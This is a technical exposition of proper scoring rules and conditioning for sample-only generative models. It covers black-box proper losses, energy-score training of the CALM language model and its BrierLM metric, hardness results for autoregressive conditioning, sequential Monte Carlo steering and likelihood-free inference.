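They state this for the case where both model densities are known and only $q$ has to be sampled, but it can't be right there, because if the two models are identical, the difference is known to be zero without any data. The bound does hold for two sample-only generators with $N$ samples from each, even if $q$ is known exactly. If the generator that never makes hail is altered so that, on average, one draw in $N$ comes from the true distribution, there is at least a one in four chance that $N$ draws include none of these. Nobody can then tell the altered generator from the original. But the original's extra log-loss is infinite, while the altered one's is at most $\log N$, which is 13.8 nats for a million samples. An interval that is valid for every possible generator has to allow for both values.

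Practical estimators get around this by assuming that the ratio is a smooth function that a network can learn, which may well be reasonable. Amalanshu and colleagues tested several estimators on problems with known answers, including digits compressed to 14 numbers and encyclopedia articles compressed to 64. They found that also training the estimator on samples from $q$, the distribution over which its output will be averaged, usually reduced the error. In the hardest of these digit and article problems, the typical divergence between the two models was about 19 nats. The log-likelihoods of the VAE and the GAN that Wu and colleagues trained on uncompressed digits differed by 364 nats.

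## Scoring a model that only gives samples

A model that only gives samples doesn't report the probability it assigns to an outcome, but a judge can draw some samples and compare their frequencies with the true ones. The simplest version of this comparison fails as a scoring method, even when the judge knows the true distribution exactly.

Take a coin that lands heads with probability $q = 0.1$, and a generator whose coin lands heads with probability $p$. The judge draws $n$ flips from the generator, works out the share of heads $\hat p$, and charges the squared distance between the two lists of frequencies:

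$$L = (\hat p - q)^2 + \big((1-\hat p)-(1-q)\big)^2 = 2(\hat p - q)^2.$$

The share $\hat p$ is right on average, but it varies from batch to batch with variance $p(1-p)/n$. The expected penalty is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = 2(p-q)^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The first part is smallest at $p = q$. The second part falls as the generator's coin becomes more predictable, so a generator can lower its penalty by moving towards certainty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best coin for the generator to use:

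$$p^* = \frac{2nq-1}{2n-2}.$$

With ten flips, the best coin's probability is 1/18, or about 0.056. That coin has an expected penalty of 0.0144, while the correct coin has 0.018. Frongillo and colleagues use a coin of this kind to show that the naive score is not proper for any sample size. More flips reduce the distortion but never remove it. With 100 flips, the best coin's probability is 0.096.

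The score distorts rare outcomes most, because the best $p$ is zero whenever $q$ is at most $1/(2n)$. For example, if the score estimates how often a generator produces hail from ten draws, and the true rate is 5%, the generator scores best by never producing hail. So mode dropping can come from a badly designed score as well as from adversarial training.

The repair is to estimate the unwanted variance and subtract it. The quantity $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ has an average of exactly $p(1-p)/n$, so the corrected penalty

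$$L' = 2(\hat p - q)^2 - \frac{2\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

has an expected value of $2(p-q)^2$, which is lowest only for the correct coin. A single batch can now score below zero. Ten flips with one head get −0.02, and ten flips with none get +0.02. The correction also needs at least two flips, since one flip gives no information about variance.

### Counting matches

In practice the judge doesn't know the true distribution either and has only samples from it. Frongillo and colleagues call a loss *black-box proper* if it uses only samples from the model and from the data, and its expected value is lowest when the two distributions match. To get one, expand the squared distance:

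$$\sum_x (p_x-q_x)^2 = \sum_x p_x^2 - 2\sum_x p_x q_x + \sum_x q_x^2.$$

Each sum on the right is the chance that two draws are the same. In the first sum both draws come from the model, in the second one comes from each source, and in the third both come from the data. The judge can estimate all three by counting matching pairs, and two draws from each source are enough, however many outcomes are possible. The third sum doesn't depend on the model, so the judge can drop it. The remaining terms are the expected Brier score with its sign reversed, and estimating them takes two draws from the model and only one from the data. Forecasters need a score that works with one draw from the data because, as Frongillo and colleagues point out, the weather on a given day happens only once.

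A score that uses only one draw from the model cannot be strictly proper. The expected penalty is an average of the penalties for the separate outcomes, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a model minimizes it by always producing the outcome with the lowest penalty. If all the penalties are equal, every model does equally well. The linear score, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating, has the same defect.

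These are cases of a general result. With $n$ draws, the chance of any sequence is a product of $n$ of the model's probabilities. The expected score is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the score for its sequence, so it is a polynomial in the model's probabilities of degree at most $n$. Frongillo and colleagues also prove the converse. A measure of the mismatch between $p$ and $q$ is a *proper divergence* if it is smallest when they are equal. A judge with a fixed number of draws can estimate a proper divergence without bias exactly when it is a polynomial in the model's probabilities, and the number of draws needed is the polynomial's degree. The sum of the fourth powers of the differences, for example, needs four draws.

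The cross-entropy, $-\sum_x q_x \ln p_x$, is not a polynomial, because it becomes infinite when $p_x$ reaches zero for an outcome that can happen, while a polynomial stays finite. Suppose the true chance of hail is 5% and a judge scores a model from ten draws. A correct model produces a batch with no hail 60% of the time. If the judge gives such a batch an infinite penalty when it hails, the correct model's average penalty is infinite. If the judge gives it a finite penalty, a model that never produces hail gets a finite average, although its log-loss is infinite. Even ten million draws don't solve the problem, because a correct model still has a tiny chance of showing no hail.

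Models that only give samples can therefore have strictly proper scores, but with a fixed number of draws and finitely many outcomes, the expected penalty for leaving something out has an upper limit. If the judge scores only hail against no hail, a generator that never produces hail has an expected penalty of $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ on the Brier score.

### Letting the number of draws vary

The logarithm has an expansion that shows what a fixed sample lacks:

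$$-\ln p = (1-p) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} + \cdots$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ draws all miss the outcome. Ten draws are enough to estimate the first ten terms, but the series has infinitely many. If the number of draws is random and has no upper limit, the judge has some chance of getting enough draws to estimate any given term.

The simplest scheme, called inverse binomial sampling, is to keep drawing until the model produces the outcome that occurred. If this takes $N$ draws, the penalty is $1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{N-1}$, or zero if the first draw matches. The fraction $1/k$ enters the sum only if the first $k$ draws all missed. This has probability $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the outcome, so the average penalty is exactly $-\ln p$. If it hails and the model never generates hail, the sampling never stops, which matches the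 model's infinite log-loss.

Frongillo and colleagues choose the number of draws from a Poisson distribution, which has a set mean $\alpha$ but no maximum. If $T$ of the draws miss the outcome, the penalty is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{T(T-1)\cdots(T-k+1)}{k\,\alpha^k}.$$

If the number of draws is Poisson, the product $T(T-1)\cdots(T-k+1)$ has mean $(\alpha(1-p))^k$. Dividing by $\alpha^k$ leaves $(1-p)^k$, so the expected penalty is again the whole series. The same batch can be used to score every outcome in the data. The penalty for any single batch is finite, even when the expected penalty is infinite.

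An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. In a later version of their paper, Frongillo and colleagues tested the method on distributions over 10,000 outcomes with frequencies that fall off like those of words in a language. With more than about 92,000 samples in total, the average over 30 trials was within about 10% of the true cross-entropy, but the Poisson estimate was consistently too low. The formula suggests that this is because the penalty grows so quickly when $T$ is far above $\alpha$ that its variance is infinite, and the correct average depends on huge values that 30 trials are unlikely to include. Frongillo and colleagues also found that a judge should put all the samples into one large batch for the cross-entropy, while the batch size made little difference for the squared distance.

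Drawing until a match is much steadier, with a standard deviation below 1.29 nats for any $p$, but the wait can be very long. An outcome with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws on average to match. If the model is correct, that outcome also occurs with probability $p$, so each possible outcome adds one draw to the average wait. The average wait is therefore four draws for the town's four kinds of day, and more than $10^{450}$ for texts of 100 tokens.

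### Replacing matches with distances

The Brier score has a similar problem with photographs. Two generated pictures are almost never identical, and neither ever equals the real one, so counting matches gives zero for good and bad generators alike. When outcomes are numbers or vectors, the judge can measure how far apart they are instead. The energy score does this. Written as a penalty, it is

$$S(P, y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|,$$

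where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the model $P$ and $y$ is the outcome. The first term is lower when the samples lie close to the outcome. The second gives credit for distance between samples, which stops them from collapsing onto a single value. For a single number, the energy score is exactly twice the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which statisticians usually write as

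$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P,y) = \int \big(F(u) - \mathbf{1}\{u \ge y\}\big)^2\,du.$$

Here $F(u)$ is the probability the model gives to values up to $u$, and $\mathbf{1}\{u \ge y\}$ is 1 when $u$ is at or above the outcome $y$ and 0 when it is below. Developers of some weather models train them directly on the CRPS.

Suppose that after a cloudy morning it rains 60% of the time, and the afternoon is 10 degrees if it rains and 20 degrees if it stays dry. A collapsed model that always gives 10 degrees is off by 4 degrees on average. A correct model is off by 4.8, because its samples are sometimes 20 degrees on a wet day and 10 on a dry one. The first term alone would favour the collapsed model. But the correct model's samples differ from each other by 4.8 degrees on average, so its energy score is $2 \times 4.8 - 4.8 = 4.8$, while the collapsed model gets $2 \times 4 - 0 = 8$.

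To see that the correct distribution always wins, compare a model's expected score with the score of the truth. Let $Y$ and $Y'$ be independent draws from the true distribution, and let $Q(u)$ be the true probability of values up to $u$. The difference is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'| = 2\int \big(F(u)-Q(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

This holds because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval between them. The average distance between $X$ and $Y$ is therefore the chance that $u$ falls between them, integrated over all $u$. That chance is $F(1-Q) + Q(1-F)$. Writing the other two averages similarly and combining all three gives the integral of the square on the right, which can't be negative and is zero only if the two distributions agree.

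The argument extends to vectors because a vector's length is proportional to the average length of its projections onto lines in all directions. The excess score is therefore an average of one-dimensional excess scores, and two distributions with the same projection onto every line are identical.

With $N$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, an unbiased estimate of the energy score is

$$\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i}\|x_i-y\| - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

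Dividing the second sum by $N^2$ would repeat the mistake of the naive coin score. It would count each sample's zero distance from itself, understate the spread and favour overconfident models. In the temperature example with two samples, a model would score best by giving 10 degrees a 70% chance instead of 60%. With eight samples, the best-scoring chance would be about 61%.

The energy score still penalizes omissions only lightly. If a value occurs 5% of the time and lies 10 degrees from the only other possible value, leaving it out raises the expected score from 0.95 to 1.00. The penalty grows with the distance between the missing outcome and the rest, which makes sense for temperatures, but other kinds of outcomes need a meaningful measure of distance first.

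### A language model that predicts vectors

Text has no natural distance between outcomes, but we can create one by turning pieces of text into vectors. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a language model built on this idea. CALM doesn't give a probability for every token, unlike the translation models that Shao had earlier helped to train on the Brier and spherical scores.

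CALM was designed to be faster than an ordinary language model, which runs once for every token. It predicts a chunk of $K$ tokens at once, usually four. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{18}$ possible chunks of four, too many for a network to output a probability for each. So Shao and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses each chunk into a vector and a decoder that recovers the tokens from it. A vector of ten numbers was enough to recover four tokens almost perfectly, but small errors in it could make the decoder produce unrelated text. So they used 128 numbers and added noise during training, and the decoder still recovered over 99.9% of tokens.

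The language model then predicts the next vector. A transformer encodes the text so far as a hidden state. A small network, the generative head, takes that state and random noise and outputs a vector in one pass. The decoder then turns the vector into four tokens. The head works like a GAN's generator with the previous text as an extra input.

Shao and colleagues train the head on the energy score, using eight samples from the model at each step. The encoder outputs a bell curve for each chunk instead of a single vector, so they also draw 100 target vectors from that curve. All 100 represent the same chunk, the one that occurred in the text, so they make the estimate less noisy but add no information about what other text could have followed.

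Using more than two model samples improved quality only modestly in shorter training runs. BrierLM, a score that rises as the model improves, was 4.37 with two samples, 4.70 with eight and 4.72 with twelve. By the polynomial theorem, the Brier score needs at least two samples, and the energy score needs two for the same reason.

They also varied the exponent in a more general energy score, which raises every distance to a power $\beta$ and is strictly proper for $\beta$ between 0 and 2. Values from 1 to 1.75 all worked, with 1 the best. Training failed at 0.75, which they attribute to exploding gradients. At 2 the quality score fell to zero, and a short calculation shows what goes wrong:

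$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-y\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|^2 = 2\,\|\mathbb{E}X - y\|^2.$$

The spread cancels, so the score depends only on the mean of the samples. In the temperature example, a model that always gives 14 degrees would score as well as the correct one, although the temperature is never 14. Similarly, the average of several text vectors may not decode to sensible text. The experiment shows the difference between a proper score and a strictly proper one unusually clearly.

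*Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* applies energy-score training to images. This lets a model generate an image one part at a time using continuous values, without first converting images into discrete codes.

### Measuring quality with two samples

The energy score can't compare CALM with an ordinary language model, because its size depends on how the autoencoder arranges the vectors. Shao and colleagues therefore decode the samples and estimate the Brier score of the tokens. For two independent samples $x_1, x_2$ and the actual text $y$, the estimate is

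$$\mathbf{1}\{x_1 = y\} + \mathbf{1}\{x_2 = y\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_1 = x_2\}.$$

Each sample that matches the actual text adds a point, and a match between the two samples subtracts one. Suppose a model gives rain a 0.6 chance after a cloudy morning, and it rains. The estimate is −1 if both samples are dry, which has probability 0.16, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 0.68, exactly the Brier reward for stating 0.6 when it rains. A single estimate gives very little information, but the average over a large test set can be precise.

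BrierLM is the geometric mean of the estimated Brier scores for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, multiplied by 100. Taking the geometric mean of these four unbiased estimates introduces a bias, which should be negligible on a large test set. Even a perfect model would score well below 100, because the next words in a text can't be predicted exactly.

BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with cross-entropy (a higher BrierLM goes with a lower loss), and Shao and colleagues conclude that it is a trustworthy substitute. But they measured the correlation on ordinary transformers trained on log-loss, at different sizes and stages of training, so it may not hold for CALM. In the earlier translation experiments, further training on the Brier score made log-loss much worse while translations improved. CALM could likewise give almost no probability to many rare continuations with little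 effect on BrierLM, because the Brier score barely penalizes this.

### Performance and cost

Shao and colleagues trained CALM and ordinary transformers on the Pile, a large collection of text, and tested them on Wikipedia articles. The computation figures for CALM include the autoencoder.

| Model | Parameters | Training computation (10²⁰ operations) | Computation per generated token (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
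|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-S | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Transformer-M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer-L | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

The paper's main example is CALM-M, which needs 44% less computation for training than Transformer-S and 34% less for generation. The paper calls their performance comparable, although CALM-M's score is about 5% lower. The larger models allow a better test because they can be compared at equal computation. Interpolating between Transformer-M and Transformer-L gives a BrierLM of about 8.5 at CALM-XL's training computation, which matches CALM-XL's score. At CALM-XL's computation per generated token, interpolation gives only about 7.6. At this size, then, CALM needs less computation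 than a Transformer with the same score to generate text, but no less to train, and it has more than twice as many parameters as Transformer-L.

CALM saves computation by predicting several tokens at once. With chunks of a single token, it needed more computation than an ordinary transformer and performed worse, which Shao and colleagues put down to continuous vectors being harder to predict. The two models differ in both representation and training score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the worse performance is due to giving up log-loss. Chunks of two nearly halved the computation with only a small drop in quality, chunks of four beat the transformers, and chunks of eight lowered quality more sharply. The energy-trained head scored higher than the flow-matching and diffusion heads, and it needs only one step to produce a vector.

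Later work examines other parts of the design. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) predicts a continuous vector for each token and finds that this changes the structure of the generated text even when the model converts each vector to a token immediately. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) tested whether a simpler readout could copy the decoder of the released CALM-M model. How often the readout agreed with the decoder differed greatly between vectors supplied to it and vectors the model generated. This is a reason to test decoders on generated vectors as well as on encoded text, but it doesn't measure CALM's performance or efficiency. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) objects that models of this kind need special decoding procedures. Its own model predicts vectors only as an extra training task and still generates text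 token by token, so it still assigns probabilities to tokens.

### Objective and access

CALM trains on a strictly proper score and has no computable density, so strict propriety does not require an explicit density. All four combinations of objective and access exist:

| Training objective | Density available | Samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper score | Language model or normalizing flow trained on log-loss | CALM, trained on the energy score |
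| Adversarial | Flow-GAN's normalizing flow, trained against a discriminator | Ordinary GAN generator |

Frongillo and colleagues don't count adversarial losses among their proper losses, because an adversarial loss correctly measures the model's distance from the data only when the discriminator is the best possible one. The energy score doesn't need a discriminator.

Some methods used after training need log-probabilities, which CALM can't compute. Common reinforcement-learning methods raise the log-probability of rewarded answers. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, often minimizes the KL divergence between their distributions. Shao and colleagues leave open how to adapt either method to a model that only gives samples.

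## Conditioning on an observation

Reinforcement learning and distillation change a model's weights. Users also want to give a finished model a fact and get new predictions without any further training. Conditioning means passing from a distribution to the one that holds once some fact $b$ is given:

$$p(a \mid b) = \frac{p(a, b)}{p(b)}.$$

The denominator, called the marginal, is the total probability of all outcomes in which $b$ holds. In the town with four kinds of day, the chance that a rainy day began cloudy is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

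Someone who has only the sealed box can get the same answer by pressing the button many times, discarding the dry days, and finding the fraction of rainy days that had cloudy mornings. This method, called rejection sampling, works for any fact that one can check, and the samples it keeps are exact samples from the conditional distribution. The average number of draws per kept sample is one over the probability of the event. Rain falls on three days in ten, so each rainy day takes about 1/0.3 = 3.3 presses. Estimating the 0.8 with a standard error of 0.02 takes 400 rainy days, or about 1,300 presses. For a one-in-a-million event, each kept sample takes a million draws on average, and the same precision takes 400 million.

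A sample-only model can therefore condition on common events. An explicit density would be an advantage if it avoided the computation that conditioning on rare events requires.

### When the known part comes last

An autoregressive model needs no extra computation to condition on an observation that is the beginning of the sequence, because its output after that beginning already follows the conditional distribution. This holds even for a prompt with a probability of one in $10^{100}$.

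Conditioning on facts about later parts is harder. The weather model produces the morning first, so we can read off the chance of rain after cloud. To get the chance of cloud given rain, we must first compute the total chance of rain, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30, which has only two terms. Filling one blank in an otherwise fixed sentence means scoring 32,000 candidate tokens, which is still manageable. But if only the last of 100 tokens is fixed, the sum covers about $10^{446}$ possible beginnings. Conditioning on a global property, such as a program running without errors, requires a sum over all possible texts. Normalizing flows have a similar problem. They give the density of a whole picture, but the density of its top half is an integral over every possible bottom half.

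A density lets us compare two complete texts that satisfy the condition with little computation. Conditioning divides both probabilities by the same marginal, so their ratio stays the same. This helps only after someone has found the texts.

### A proof that conditioning can be hard

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under a standard assumption of computer science, no shortcut can compute these sums in every case. The proof uses logical formulas such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)". A solution assigns true or false to each letter so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to find one for every formula. The distribution in the proof covers texts of 0s and 1s that each encode a formula followed by one of its solutions. A text with $n$ symbols has weight $(1/3)^{n+1}$.

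These weights come from one of the simplest autoregressive models, which outputs 0, 1 or "stop" with probability 1/3 each at every step. The distribution is this model conditioned on the text being a formula with a correct solution. We can easily score a complete text, up to a constant, by checking the solution and counting the symbols.

The next-symbol probabilities are hard to compute. Given a formula $\varphi$, we can put a new variable in front and build a larger formula that is true when all the variables are 0, or when the new variable is 1 and $\varphi$ is true. The larger formula always has a solution, but it has one beginning with 1 exactly when $\varphi$ has a solution. Anyone who could compute the probability that the next symbol is 1 could therefore tell whether $\varphi$ has a solution by checking whether that probability is zero.

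The proof assumes that no fast algorithm solves all such problems, even with a precomputed table of moderate size. A trained network's weights are a table of this kind, so the result still holds with more data or longer training. Lin and colleagues also prove that, for some distributions, no fast method, even a randomized one, can estimate all the nonzero next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor.

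This is a worst-case result. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether most easily checked properties cause the same difficulty, and the conditions people use in practice rarely resemble logical puzzles. The difficulty also applies to models that only give samples, because a fast way to sample solutions to any given formula would also solve the puzzles.

A model can represent more distributions by writing a hidden draft before the visible text. For example, it can first choose a hidden solution and then write a puzzle which that solution solves, so that every puzzle it produces is solvable. The visible text is easy to sample, but its probability is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible drafts. Similarly, when a language model reasons before answering, we can compute the probability of its reasoning and answer together, but for the answer alone it is effectively a sample-only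 model.

### Steering with weights

In practice, developers use approximations. The simplest is to block every token that would break the condition and rescale the probabilities of the others. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues call this locally constrained decoding in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). It can badly distort the distribution. Suppose we require rain in the town. Rain can follow either kind of morning, so the method blocks nothing in the morning, and 40% of days begin cloudy. It then blocks "dry" in the afternoon, which makes every day rainy but leaves the share of cloudy mornings at 40%, when it should be 80%.

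The repair is to weight each day by the probability that the blocking left over. Only 0.1 of the afternoon's probability remains after a clear morning, while 0.6 remains after a cloudy one. The weighted shares are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which gives 80% cloudy mornings again. More generally, the weight after step $t$ is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} \cdot \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\Phi(x_{\le t})}{\Phi(x_{<t})},$$

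where $p$ is the model, $q$ is the proposal distribution that actually supplies the tokens, and $\Phi$ is a score for how well the text so far meets the condition. This is where the model's explicit probabilities come in.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies these weights to a population of unfinished texts, called particles. It extends each particle by a token, updates its weight and, when the weights have become too unequal, resamples by copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights. For example, if six of ten days have clear mornings, with weight 0.1 each, and four have cloudy mornings, with weight 0.6 each, resampling leaves two clear and eight cloudy mornings on average. The mean weight is 0.30, which is the probability of rain. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that importance sampling estimates this marginal probability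 without bias, but its estimate of the conditional distribution is biased for any finite number of particles and converges to the exact distribution only as that number grows.

Loula and colleagues tested SMC with ten particles on four tasks. In one, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model translated a description of a goal into a formal planning language, and its accuracy rose from 6.3% to 41.9%. In another, accuracy at writing database queries rose from 53.1% to 62.0%.

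The weights account for only part of these gains. For database queries, blocking ungrammatical tokens gave 55.9%, and adding the weights raised this to 59.7%. On the planning task, the weights made no significant difference. Most of the improvement there came from an outside check that simulated a known correct plan and compared the result with the model's proposed goal. A user without a correct plan couldn't run that check.

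Weighting alone still requires many particles when the condition is rare. Loula and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal. If the proposal is the unmodified model and the condition is a yes-or-no fact $b$, this divergence is exactly $-\log p(b)$, so the number of particles needed is on the order of $1/p(b)$, as with rejection sampling. A proposal that favours the condition can reduce this number, as can checks that eliminate bad texts early. On three of the four tasks, SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well as applying the weights only at the end.

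Some versions of SMC don't need the model's probabilities. McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, steered small language models towards grammar that English learners should practise, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". A simple program checked unfinished replies for promising signs, and a parser checked finished ones. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of replies containing the right construction rose from 58% to 98%, beating the best earlier result, which came from a model 140 times larger. They kept only the highest-weighted reply each time, so the experiment measured how often replies met the condition, not whether they followed the correct conditional distribution.

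McCurdy and colleagues used the model itself as the proposal, so $p/q$ is always 1 and the weights depend only on the checks. The method therefore needs only a model that generates in steps and a program that can check partial outputs. CALM, which produces chunks of text without computing their probabilities, could in principle use it, but a GAN generator could not, because it produces the whole image at once and leaves no partial output to check.

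The model's probabilities are needed when the tokens come from another source. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts text for a larger one. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) weights each drafted token by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so both models must provide them.

### Conditional GANs and searching the noise

A GAN can learn to condition on an observation if the developer chooses the kind of observation before training. In a conditional GAN, which Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in the original GAN paper, both networks receive the condition as an extra input. The discriminator learns to distinguish real pairs, such as "rain" with a cloudy morning, from pairs in which the generator produced the morning. At the ideal optimum, the generator's distribution is correct for every condition that occurs in the data. Sampling a morning given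 rain then takes one pass through the generator, even if rain is rare.

The main difficulty is in training, which needs data that include the condition. A generator trained to produce mornings for "rain" and "dry" can't be conditioned on the afternoon being above 20 degrees unless one retrains it or discards samples. The generator also doesn't give the probability of rain.

With an ordinary generator, users can search for noise that reproduces the observation, a method called GAN inversion. Suppose only the top half of a photograph survives. The search starts from a random noise vector $z$, compares the top half of $G(z)$ with the surviving half, and repeatedly adjusts $z$ to reduce the difference. The bottom half of the resulting picture is a possible completion. The search often takes hundreds of passes through the network and gives one completion, with no indication of how probable it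 is.

The weather sampler described earlier prints a rainy day when $z$ is between 0.54 and 0.60, which gives a clear morning, or above 0.76, which gives a cloudy one. A search for a $z$ that reproduces the rain may stop in either range, and the $z$ it finds doesn't show how probable each kind of morning is. The lengths of the ranges, 0.06 and 0.24, show that a cloudy morning is four times as probable as a clear one given the rain.

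A slower method can recover these proportions, because we know the density of the noise even when we don't know the density of the pictures. If the observation $y$ may contain small random errors, then

$$p(z \mid y) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\mathcal{N}\big(y;\, A\,G(z),\, \sigma^2 I\big),$$

where $A$ picks out the part of the picture that we observed. Both factors are easy to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each $z$ in proportion to this product, then supplies noise vectors that the generator turns into a varied set of completions. This can be slow, since the annealed importance sampling of Wu and colleagues works with distributions of the same form and took 10,000 stages per run. If an observation is outside the generator's range, as some real digits were for their GANs, a search can only find the nearest thing the generator can make.

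### Inferring causes from simulations

Scientists who use simulators usually want to condition on observed data $x$ to learn which simulator settings $\theta$ could have produced it. In the simplest form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), they draw $\theta$ from a prior distribution, run the simulator and keep $\theta$ if the result is close enough to $x$.

This is rejection sampling with a tolerance, which we need because continuous data never match exactly. If the density at 20 degrees is 0.1 per degree and we accept simulated afternoons within 0.05 degrees of 20, we keep about one in 100. With ten such independent measurements, about one simulation in $10^{20}$ would match them all. ABC therefore usually compares a few summary statistics instead of the full data. It recovers the distribution of $\theta$ given that the summaries roughly match, which may be less informative than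 the distribution given the data.

Another approach is to learn the ratio

$$r(\theta, x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(\theta \mid x) = r(\theta, x)\, p(\theta).$$

In the town, rain is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 times as probable after a cloudy morning as it is overall. Multiplying this ratio by the prior probability of cloud, 0.4, gives 0.8, the probability that the morning was cloudy given that it rained. A classifier can learn the ratio by being trained to distinguish simulations run at one value of $\theta$ from simulations run at values drawn from the prior. The algebra is the same as for a GAN's best discriminator. The ratio was of little use for a GAN because both densities were unknown, but here we know the prior and can multiply it by the ratio to get the posterior.

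Dinev and Gutmann (2018), in *Dynamic Likelihood-free Inference via Ratio Estimation (DIRE)*, applied this to models of time series. They trained a network on 100,000 simulations to predict the settings from the data, and used its predictions as summary statistics. They then trained a classifier for each value of $\theta$, with 1,000 simulations from each source. On two models whose exact answers can be computed, the average KL divergence between the exact and estimated distributions was 0.48 and 0.84 nats, compared with 0.75 and 1.38 for summaries chosen by experts. These errors are still large, since forecasting a 90% chance of rain when the true chance is 60% gives a divergence of only 0.31 nats. But the classifiers can be reused for new observations without more simulations.

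A classifier for this purpose must give accurate ratios as well as correct labels. Brehmer, Louppe and colleagues (2018), in *Mining gold from implicit models to improve likelihood-free inference*, note that one can calibrate the classifier afterwards if its output always rises, or always falls, as the true ratio increases. They also improve the training by using information from inside the simulator. Their example is a board of nails through which balls fall into bins. Many paths $z$ lead to the same bin $x$, so the probability of a bin is a sum over many paths, but the probability of a single path is a product of known chances of bouncing left or right. The program can therefore compute, for every simulated ball, how many times more probable its path is under settings $\theta_0$ than under $\theta_1$.

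They train a network to predict this path ratio from the bin alone, using squared error. The best prediction is the average over all paths that lead to that bin, and this average is exactly the ratio we want:

$$\int p(z \mid x, \theta_1)\, \frac{p(x, z \mid \theta_0)}{p(x, z \mid \theta_1)}\, dz = \frac{p(x \mid \theta_0)}{p(x \mid \theta_1)}.$$

Brehmer and colleagues report that the extra information makes inference more accurate and reduces the number of simulations needed. This method doesn't work for an ordinary GAN generator, which draws all its noise at the start and then follows fixed calculations, so it has no later random steps with probabilities to record.

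### Temperature with and without probabilities

Temperature is a simple way to reweight outcomes without conditioning on a new fact. Sampling at temperature $T$ replaces each probability $P(x)$ with a value proportional to $P(x)^{1/T}$, so temperatures below 1 favour the more probable outcomes. At $T = 1/2$, the chance of rain after a cloudy morning rises from 0.6 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. A language model does this with almost no extra computation by dividing its logits by $T$ before converting them to probabilities.

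CALM has no such logits for its chunks, so Shao and colleagues worked out how to get the same result from samples. For $T = 1/n$, they draw $n$ samples and keep the outcome only if all of them agree. The chance that all $n$ draws equal $x$ is $P(x)^n$, so the accepted outcomes have exactly the right distribution. The expected number of draws is

$$\frac{n}{\sum_x P(x)^n}.$$

The expected number of draws for the rain forecast at $T = 1/2$ is 2 / 0.52, or about 3.8. For a model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 chunks of text, it is 2,000 at $T = 1/2$ and three million at $T = 1/3$.

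Other temperatures need a further stage. Suppose $1/T = n + \alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. After $n$ agreeing draws give a candidate $x$, the algorithm keeps drawing until it gets $x$ again, but after the $i$-th miss it has probability $\alpha/i$ of discarding $x$ and starting over. The candidate survives this stage with probability $P(x)^\alpha$, as required. This stage can take many draws even when $T$ is just below 1, although a single draw is enough at exactly $T = 1$. Just below 1, $\alpha$ is small, so the algorithm rarely discards a candidate, and a candidate with probability $P$ takes about $1/P$ further draws. As $T$ approaches 1 from below, the average number of draws approaches the number of possible outcomes, which is about $10^{18}$ for chunks of four tokens.

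For low temperatures, Shao and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation. It draws one large batch and counts the groups of matching samples within it. At $T = 1/2$ the groups are pairs. If one outcome appears three times, another appears twice, and no other outcome repeats, the first has three matching pairs and the second has one, so the algorithm picks them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. If the batch has no matching groups of the required size, the algorithm accepts smaller ones. The result is biased for any finite batch but approaches the correct distribution as the batch grows.

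Dividing the logits is also inexact, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Karan and Du prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) that this differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. In the town at $T = 1/2$, adjusting the morning and the afternoon separately gives a clear morning 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the four kinds of day and rescaling them gives 78%, because a clear morning leads to one very probable afternoon, while a cloudy morning splits its probability more evenly. We can get the correct 78% from the sealed box by pressing it twice and keeping the day only if both presses give the same kind. This takes about 5.3 presses per kept day.

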